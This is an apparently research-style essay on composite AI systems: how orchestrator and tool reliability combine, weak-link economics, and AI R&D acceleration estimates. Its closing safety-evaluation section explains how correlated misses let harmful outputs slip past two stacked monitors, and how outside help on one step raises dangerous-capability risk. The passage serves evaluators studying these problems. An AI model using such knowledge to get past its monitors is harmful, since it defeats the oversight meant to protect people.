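If the orchestrator chooses the better tool with probability r = 0.8, and the tools succeed 70% and 50% of the time, the system succeeds 66% of the time. The wrong choices lower the success rate by 4 points from the 70% that perfect choices would give, whereas under the product rule they would lower it by a fifth, to 56%. The orchestrator's accuracy matters much less when its only job is to choose a tool and the wrong tool can still succeed.

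### Basic tools help strong models more

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Each model worked first alone and then with basic tools, mainly search and a program that runs code. Su and colleagues don't calculate interactions, but the test with four versions of a system is easy to apply to their scores. The last two columns of the table are not in their paper.

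| Model | No tools | Basic tools | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 4.7% | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 3.6% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 1.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2% | 14.0% | 8.8 | 2.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 8.1 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 11.7 | 1.50 |

Tools raised GPT-5's score from 23.4 to 35.1 and Qwen3-8B's from 3.2 to 4.7. The gain was 10.2 points larger for GPT-5, so the better model and the tools are complements when the interaction is measured in points. On the ratio scale there is almost no interaction, because tools multiplied both models' scores by about 1.5, as a product rule predicts.

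The ratios for the other four models range from 1.2 to 2.7, so the match between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 may be a coincidence. Ratios of scores this close to zero are also unreliable. If Su and colleagues used all of the roughly 2,000 HLE questions that have no images, sampling error alone could put Qwen3-8B's ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 2. Some questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the lowest scores, and there is no reason to expect search to multiply that part.

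The result is more reliable when measured in points. Tools added 1 to 3 points for the three models that scored lowest without them, and 8 to 12 points for the other three. A model has to know what to search for and what to do with the results, and the weak models probably couldn't do either well on questions this hard.

### Strong models as tools help weak models more

Su and colleagues then let each model also call other language models, including GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and several open models for coding, mathematics and general questions. The last column gives the average number of GPT-5 calls per task across HLE and two other benchmarks.

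| Orchestrator | Basic tools only | With models as tools | Change in points | Calls to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 30.6% | +25.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8% | 25.8% | +19.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6% | 19.7% | +15.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0% | 32.8% | +18.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 34.6% | +14.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 21.2% | −13.9 | 2.7 |

The interaction is now strongly negative, at −39.8 points between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 and −11.1 points when Claude Opus 4.1 replaces GPT-5. A strong orchestrator and strong models as tools are therefore substitutes, since either can supply the knowledge a question needs.

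Qwen3-8B answered 3% of the questions correctly by itself and 31% when it could ask other models, which is good evidence that a coordinator can be far weaker than its tools. But it mostly asked GPT-5, so the system was close to being GPT-5 with an intermediary. GPT-5 with basic tools scored 4.5 points higher and cost about 30 cents per question, compared with 28 cents for the Qwen3-8B system.

GPT-5 lost 13.9 points when it was given the new tools, although it could have ignored them and kept its 35.1%, so the loss is almost a direct measure of bad coordination. It called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and GPT-5 only 2.7 times. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards models related to the orchestrator. But GPT-5 may have been following an instruction to keep costs down and misjudged how much accuracy it would lose. In a pilot study with the same prompt template, Su and colleagues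 told the orchestrators to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5-mini is cheap, and the cost per question did fall, from 30 cents to 18.

For these untrained orchestrators, the choice of which models to call seems to have mattered more than the orchestrator's own knowledge. The four that called GPT-5 at least five times per task scored between 26% and 35% on HLE, and the two that called it less often scored about 20%. Llama-3.3-70B mostly called another copy of itself and had the lowest score of all.

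### A small model trained to coordinate

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to coordinate tools by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Failed attempts earned nothing, while successful ones earned more if they were cheap and fast and used the user's preferred tools. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices between examples so that the model couldn't just memorise which tool was best.

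| System | HLE | FRAMES (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with all tools, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B, the trained version | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |

(The costs are averages over the first two benchmarks.)

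The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because the model size and tools are the same. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Orchestrator-8B also broke the pattern among the untrained models. It called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task, less often than any of them, and still scored highest.

The better-known comparison, in which Orchestrator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, beats GPT-5, calls for more caution because Orchestrator-8B had GPT-5 among its tools and its lead is small. On the 824 questions in FRAMES, its 2.3-point lead is about one standard error if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. The cost saving is much less likely to be due to chance.

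A further test replaced the models among Orchestrator-8B's tools with ones it had not seen in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and left out GPT-5. Its HLE score fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, which suggests that GPT-5 had contributed much of the original score. Orchestrator-8B was still the best coordinator, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 17.8% and the untrained Qwen3-8B at 12.6%, so it had evidently learned more than when to call GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 16.4% as orchestrator, well below the 23.4% it had reached without tools.

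Later work has found the same effect of training in other systems. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, a 2026 paper, tracks an orchestrator directing three models of about 8 billion parameters each. After one round of training, the system scored 61% on the MMLU exam, although its best member scored 78% alone. After five rounds, the system scored 83%. The members stayed the same throughout, so the coordinator accounts for both the early shortfall and the later gain over the best member.

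### Correct tools, wrong answers

Most experiments make it hard to tell a coordinator's mistakes from its tools' mistakes. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a study of ultrasonic welding, which manufacturers use in lithium-ion batteries. Existing classifiers detect from sensor data whether the welding tool is worn and whether the metal surface is clean. Agents had to answer questions such as which of eight welds showed the most wear. The researchers graded them against a short script that computes the exact answer to every question from the classifiers' outputs, so any wrong answer was the agent's mistake.

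| Model | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 18 each |
| o4-mini | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 |

All six agents had the same tools, yet correctness ranged from 39% to 100%. GPT-4.1 had to read the value for each weld, match each value to the right weld and apply the rule to all of them. Skill at choosing classifiers could not help it, because there was only one set.

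The researchers replayed 15 failures from a second set of runs. In nine, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading anything. The software kept only the last weld loaded, so every reading came from that one, and the agent then named the first weld on the list. In another failure, o4-mini passed invented sensor values to a tool that takes no input, received error messages and gave an answer anyway.

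In a later run, the researchers stopped GPT-4.1 from making several tool calls in one turn, and it answered 60 of 60 questions correctly, up from 25 of 60. Its earlier failures came from a poor match between the model and the interface. A developer who took the 39% as GPT-4.1's reliability as a coordinator, and multiplied it by the reliability of the other components, would have greatly underestimated the system's reliability after this change.

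The tasks were few and all came from one factory process. One was too easy to pass because it asked how many welds had a low-confidence classification and the answer was zero, so an agent that read the same weld eight times could have got it right. Perfect coordination also doesn't make the tools any better. The surface classifier was right only 57% of the time on conditions left out of its training, so it would be the bottleneck for questions about surfaces under any of the Claude models.

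### Specifying the calls in advance

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, compared two ways of using a model to coordinate office workflows across services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. In the first, the model makes one tool call at a time and uses each result to choose the next. In the second, it writes the whole workflow beforehand, including branches and loops, and the software then runs it without further help from the model. The benchmark has 650 workflows and 3,220 test cases. Its main score combines how well a run matches a reference run with whether the run made the required changes and no others.

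| Model | Whole workflow in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 with thinking | 60% | 68% |

Working step by step was more accurate than planning in advance for every model, though it took an average of 23 times as many model calls in the three models for which the researchers made this comparison. Working step by step lets a model see what a tool returned before it words the next request. A model that plans in advance has to state exactly what each tool will receive and which earlier result that input will come from.

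When Liu and colleagues showed models how their workflows had run and let them revise, eight models gained 6 points on average. In the three they analysed in detail, 93% of the gain came from workflows that had been invalid at first. Most invalid workflows were readable but gave a tool the wrong type of input or referred to earlier results incorrectly. A program can catch such mistakes without running the workflow, and revising with only these automatic checks as feedback achieved about three quarters of the gain.

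*Recognize Your Orchestrator*, also from 2026, reports a similar gap between a plausible plan and a working one. DeepSeek-V3.1's plans scored 80% for similarity to the reference plans, but only 30% of the tasks succeeded.

### Where the difficult work is done

If the orchestrator is the usual bottleneck, upgrading it should help more than upgrading the models under it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, code and files. An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator directed sub-agents of three sizes, writing out its reasoning before acting in some runs but not in others.

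| Size of sub-agents (parameters) | Orchestrator without reasoning | Orchestrator with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

Better sub-agents helped mainly when the orchestrator didn't reason. The largest sub-agents raised its score from 7.9 to 13.3, but raised the reasoning orchestrator's score only from 23.0 to 23.6. The interaction is −4.8 points, so reasoning and larger sub-agents were substitutes. The researchers conclude that the planner limits such systems, not the models that carry out the plan. *OptAgent*, a 2026 study of building management, tested 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist sizes and reached the same conclusion. Strong specialists added little under a weak orchestrator, and small specialists did nearly as well as large ones under a strong orchestrator.

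Another possible explanation for the GAIA result is that the orchestrator, with reasoning switched on, became less sensitive to the quality of its sub-agents because it did more of the work itself. It made 1.1 tool calls per question, down from 2.7. The scores are also consistent with a test of 165 questions, in which case the interaction of −4.8 points amounts to eight questions.

Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents must find and piece together facts from many web pages. In teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents. This held for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With Anthropic's models, strong sub-agents scored 42% under a weak orchestrator and 32% under a strong one. That difference could easily be chance, since the test used at most 100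 questions. In a separate set of trials, mixed teams of this type did 12.6 points worse on average than all-strong teams.

The two findings are compatible if the best model belongs wherever the most difficult reasoning happens, which may or may not be in the orchestrator. Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents ran searches and code on request, so the orchestrator did the difficult reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, the sub-agents probably did more of it, because they had to read the pages and decide what was relevant.

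### Can coordination be trained apart from general ability?

Knowing which model to ask looks like the most separable part of coordinating. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) moves some of that knowledge out of the orchestrator. Each available model takes a fixed 48-question test once, and the system consults the results whenever it assembles a team. An orchestrator can also learn which model to ask through training. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator initially sent a little over half of its calls to the cheaper of two models on both mathematics problems and household tasks. After training, it sent 75% to the cheaper model on mathematics problems but only 32% on household tasks.

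Wording requests for other models is a separate skill, and small models can learn it. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used only 960 problems to train small models to write plans of up to five steps, with an instruction and a chosen model for each step. The 7-billion-parameter version did better than any of the models it directed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of hard science questions, it scored 81%, while the best of those models scored 75% under the same limits.

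A version of the coordinating model with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same models in the same proportions as the larger version, but it scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger version's better instructions. Writing good instructions apparently took more general ability than choosing models.

The training results in *AgentOrch* allow a similar separation. Liu and colleagues trained five open models on 3,000 example workflows. Cases where the workflow couldn't run count as zero, so dividing the score by the share of cases that ran gives the average score on the cases that ran. The last column shows this average, which is not in their paper. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

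| Model | Score on all cases | Cases that ran | Score on cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% → 42% | 56% → 83% | 51% → 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% → 27% | 38% → 64% | 36% → 43% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4% → 24% | 11% → 52% | 38% → 46% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14% → 22% | 34% → 47% | 42% → 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13% → 20% | 25% → 43% | 51% → 46% |

Most of the improvement, and all of it for Qwen3.8-27B, came from writing more workflows that run. The workflows that became valid may have been harder ones, which would hide some improvement in the last column. Even so, the training mainly taught models to specify calls correctly, a narrow skill that general ability doesn't reliably predict. Qwen2.5 did worse at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion, just as GPT-4.1 did worse on the welding questions than its smaller relative.

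Judging replies is probably the coordinating skill that is hardest to separate from subject knowledge. An orchestrator can notice an error message or a missing weld without knowing much about the subject. To judge an expert model's answer to an HLE question, it would often need to re-derive the answer or call a checker. *SwarmBench* (2026) suggests that even large models can be strong at one coordinating skill and weaker at another. Kimi K2.5 was most dependable on tasks that depended on delegation and Qwen3.5-397B was better at combining results, while GPT-5.4 led on six of the eight tasks.

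So a small model can learn to route and specify calls well enough to direct much stronger models, at least where a wrong reply is easy to spot or the chosen tool is usually right. It is less certain how separate this skill is from general ability. Su and colleagues' main results don't include a score for Orchestrator-8B without tools. Without that score, we can't tell whether training improved only coordination or also improved ordinary problem-solving, which would have raised the score above Qwen3-8B's 3.2%.

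## What each view forecasts when the parts improve at different speeds

The orchestrator, tools and specialist models in a composite AI system tend to improve at different speeds. To forecast the whole system's performance, we need a trend for each part and a rule for how the parts' performance combines.

### A fast part and a slow part

Suppose a system has two parts that fail independently. Part A fails 20% of the time at first, and its error rate halves every year. Part B fails 10% of the time and never improves.

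| Year | A's success rate | System in series | Gain in series if A were perfect | Gain in series if B were perfect | System in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 72% | 18 points | 8 points | 98% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 9 points | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 85.5% | 4.5 points | 9.5 points | 99.5% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 87.8% | 2.3 points | 9.8 points | 99.75% |
| Eventually | 100% | 90% | 0 | 10 points | 100% |

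In series, the system gains 9 points in the first year, 4.5 in the second and about 2 in the third, and it can never pass 90%. Under the strict minimum rule, it would rise from 80% to 90% in the first year and then stop. A is the bottleneck until the two parts are level after a year, and then B becomes the bottleneck, although B hasn't changed.

A trend fitted to the early years misses the ceiling that B sets. A straight line through 72% and 81% reaches 99% in year 3. A more careful forecaster might assume that the failure rate keeps falling by about a third each year, as it did from 28% to 19%, and predict 91% in year 3 and 96% in year 5. The system actually reaches 88% and 89%. Most of the early failures come from A, so the system's overall record provides little information about B's ceiling, which separate tests of B would have revealed immediately.

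A trend fitted to the later years can instead underestimate future progress. The system gains less than two percentage points between years 3 and 5, so an observer might conclude that progress is over. If the developer then replaces B with a part that works 99% of the time, the system's success rate rises from 89% to 98%. On the amplification view, this replacement becomes more likely as A improves, because the gain from a perfect B rises from 8 points towards 10.

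When the parts work in parallel, the system starts at 98% and can gain only 2 points. But its failure rate halves every year even though B doesn't improve, because the system fails only when both parts do. If it handles a million requests a day, daily failures fall from 20,000 to 2,500 in three years, which could matter a great deal if each failure is expensive.

### Weak links in economic growth

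*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. It models production as many tasks whose outputs are combined with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. This corresponds to an exponent of about −2.3 in the generalised mean, so the scarcest tasks are weak links that count for much more than the rest. Within each task, though, machines can fully replace workers.

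Some of the evidence for an elasticity below 1 comes from computers. Jones and Tonetti noted in a January version of the paper that information technology's share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far more plentiful. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti first use the model to account for past growth. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing in itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same, but the benefit comes afterwards as the machine keeps improving.

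Suppose that in year 3 a new AI part can do B's job in the two-part system with the same 10% error rate, and that this rate will halve every year. Replacing B makes no difference in year 3, but by year 5 the system succeeds 97% of the time if B is replaced, compared with 89% if it isn't.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Machines would have become far better at the tasks they already did, but the remaining tasks would have held back output. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1987, the car industry would have lost at least 57% of this growth and the computer industry at least 20%.

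These figures depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when each became automated. This put the automated share in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case for the main result would largely disappear. The results also depend on the elasticity. The share of growth that would have been lost without further automation is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5. The second figure would mean that productivity would have fallen.

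### What weak links imply for AI-driven growth

Suppose AI made one group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of output. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at the same elasticity (they report 18%). At an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

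They also simulate growth when automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines continue to improve as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, when machines take over the last weak links, unless some essential task always requires a person. Income can't be infinite, so this means that growth accelerates until the model no longer applies.

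The simulations based on private business also show that long-run growth can be hard to predict from early data, because two versions with very different outcomes are almost identical for the first 75 years. In one, machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In the other, people always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year.

The numbers are still preliminary. The January version used an elasticity of 0.5 and estimated a 19% income gain in 2060. In a later version's faster scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

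### Can AI improve or replace the weak links?

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But someone who accepts the formula can still expect rapid growth if they think AI will take over the remaining tasks quickly.

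Past automation may be a poor guide to that speed. Engineers had to invent a separate machine for each kind of work, such as harvesting or typing, but a new general-purpose AI model can improve at thousands of tasks at once. If all the parts of a composite system use the same model, one release may upgrade every part. If the error rates of both A and B halved every year, the series system would go from 72% to 85.5%, 92.6% and 96.3% over three years, with no ceiling below 100%.

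This reply is strong for work done entirely on computers but weaker for the whole economy. Better language models alone won't automate tasks like rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, two examples Jones and Tonetti mention. AI could still raise output in such tasks by freeing people to spend more time on them, the mechanism Gans and Goldfarb describe.

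Developers can also remove a weak link by redesigning the process. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey applies the O-ring model to AI's uneven abilities and expects people to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is very reliable at every step. For example, an agent that handles phone calls badly would do better if suppliers took orders through a website. A forecast based on the existing sequence would treat phone calls as a lasting bottleneck.

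### Can research labour replace computing power?

For forecasts of AI itself, weak links matter most in AI research. Even if AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour, progress might still depend on the computing power available for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first empirical estimate of how well labour can replace computing power, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so choosing experiments better could make up for running fewer. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero, which means extra labour would achieve little without more computing power.

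The estimates also rest on limited data about what AI companies spend on research computing and wages. They are too far apart to support a confident forecast, but they raise the useful question of how often researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method's success in a small model reliably predicts its success in a large one, computing power is a weaker constraint.

Computing power for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers human labour, training data, and the computing power needed to train models and run AI researchers. Each could limit progress if the other inputs can't easily replace it. The bottleneck could therefore move several times, as it moved from A to B.

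*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that forecasts often combine. Efficiency gains let the same computing power do more of the research tasks that AI can already do. Capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, so the human-only tasks eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve, much as they do in the economy with frozen automation. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it describes only one of the possible bottlenecks.

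### OpenAI's task-level figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Their success rates vary widely by task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed an estimated 79% of training-run monitoring tasks without human help, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

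The product of these rates is 20% and their average is 52%, but neither measures how much agents speed up research. People take over the tasks that agents fail at, so the speed-up depends on how much time each kind of task takes. Suppose research consisted only of these two kinds of task, in fixed proportions, and delegating and checking work took no time.

| Share of working time originally spent on monitoring | Human time still needed | Speed-up |
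|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 26% | 3.8 times |

If checking an agent's work took a fifth as long as doing the task, the speed-up in the middle row would fall to 1.5. If most research time were spent waiting for computing power, there would be almost no speed-up in any row.

Even if AI did one kind of task perfectly and for free, the effect on total output would depend on the composition rule. Suppose AI takes over all the coding, which used to take half of a team's time, and the coders move to other research work. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the team gets twice as much done. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3, the team gets 2.7 times as much done, because extra code can replace some of the other work. If the coders can't do the other work, output doesn't change in the first case and rises by 35%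 in the second.

Success rates can also rise because people delegate easier tasks. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months, the rise from 23% to 46% could come entirely from an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72%. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would separate improvements in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

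Task counts may miss some abilities, such as research judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra. They said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Judgement may therefore be a weak link that is already improving, though a few interviews can't show how fast.

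### Measuring the whole

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* instead estimates the speed of the whole process. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

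METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress may also be slower on harder-to-grade work than on clearly defined tasks.

An estimate of the whole already includes the effects of any current bottleneck, so it needs a composition rule only to forecast future performance. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a slow part can quickly become limiting once the fast parts improve.

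Such estimates are also hard to reconcile with figures for the parts. Anthropic calculates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time. If AI had removed that 26%, and staff had spread their time over the rest in fixed proportions, they would have done about 1.35 times as much work. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate of 1.9, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and a given increase in research work needn't produce an equal increase in the rate of progress.

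By contrast, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note based on public records, found no clear acceleration in seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish. It did find clear changes in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The note is weak evidence about current progress inside AI companies, because they may keep many of their best optimisations private and the comparison ends before the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

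### What a forecaster should measure

A forecaster should test each part alone on a fixed set of tasks, with inputs like those the part receives in the real system. Repeating the tests over time would show that A is improving and B isn't. This takes continual work, because tests of strong models go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

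The forecaster can't infer the composition rule from separate trends, so they should also test improvements together and measure their interaction. When the better parts don't exist yet, the forecaster can often imitate them by supplying correct outputs. Supplying perfect outputs for A in year 0 would raise the series system from 72% to 90%. This would show, years before A came close to perfection, that improving A alone could not raise the system above 90%.

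The forecast also has to allow for design changes, such as a new checker, more attempts or a different division of work between people and AI. If B's failures are independent across attempts and a perfect checker lets it retry once, its success rate rises from 90% to 99%. This raises the series system's ceiling too, although neither model has improved. A forecaster who tracks only the models' scores could not explain the increase.

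### What separate tests miss in safety evaluations

Testing parts separately can overstate what a system can do, because errors accumulate and parts often do worse when their inputs come from other parts. It can also understate what the system can do, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the table task alone but succeeded with a partner.

The second kind of error is especially important in tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a harmful project requires five independent steps in series, and a model succeeds at the fifth only 2% of the time. With help from another model, a specialised tool or a person, a user might be able to complete that step 90% of the time.

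| Success rate on each of the other four steps | Model does all five steps | User gets help with the fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (older model) | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 90% (newer model) | 1.3% | 59% |

An evaluator who tests each model alone would see success rise from 0.1% to 1.3% and might conclude that both are fairly safe. But with outside help on one step, the newer model makes the project more likely than not to succeed. Evaluators should therefore also test the model with the best help a user could realistically get for its weakest step.

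Separate tests of safeguards are more likely to overstate how well they work together. If one monitor misses 5% of harmful outputs and another misses 10%, together they miss 0.5% when their failures are independent, but 5% when the second misses everything the first misses. Attackers will look for outputs that get past both, so assuming independence is particularly risky.

A single score for a model's general ability hides much of this. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring a model's full profile of strengths and weaknesses. This would help evaluators find the steps where a user would need help and the strengths that are dangerous by themselves.

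Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its risks arrive sooner. If an economy depends on many essential links, damaging one of them can do great harm. A model that is superhuman only at software engineering couldn't automate the economy, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
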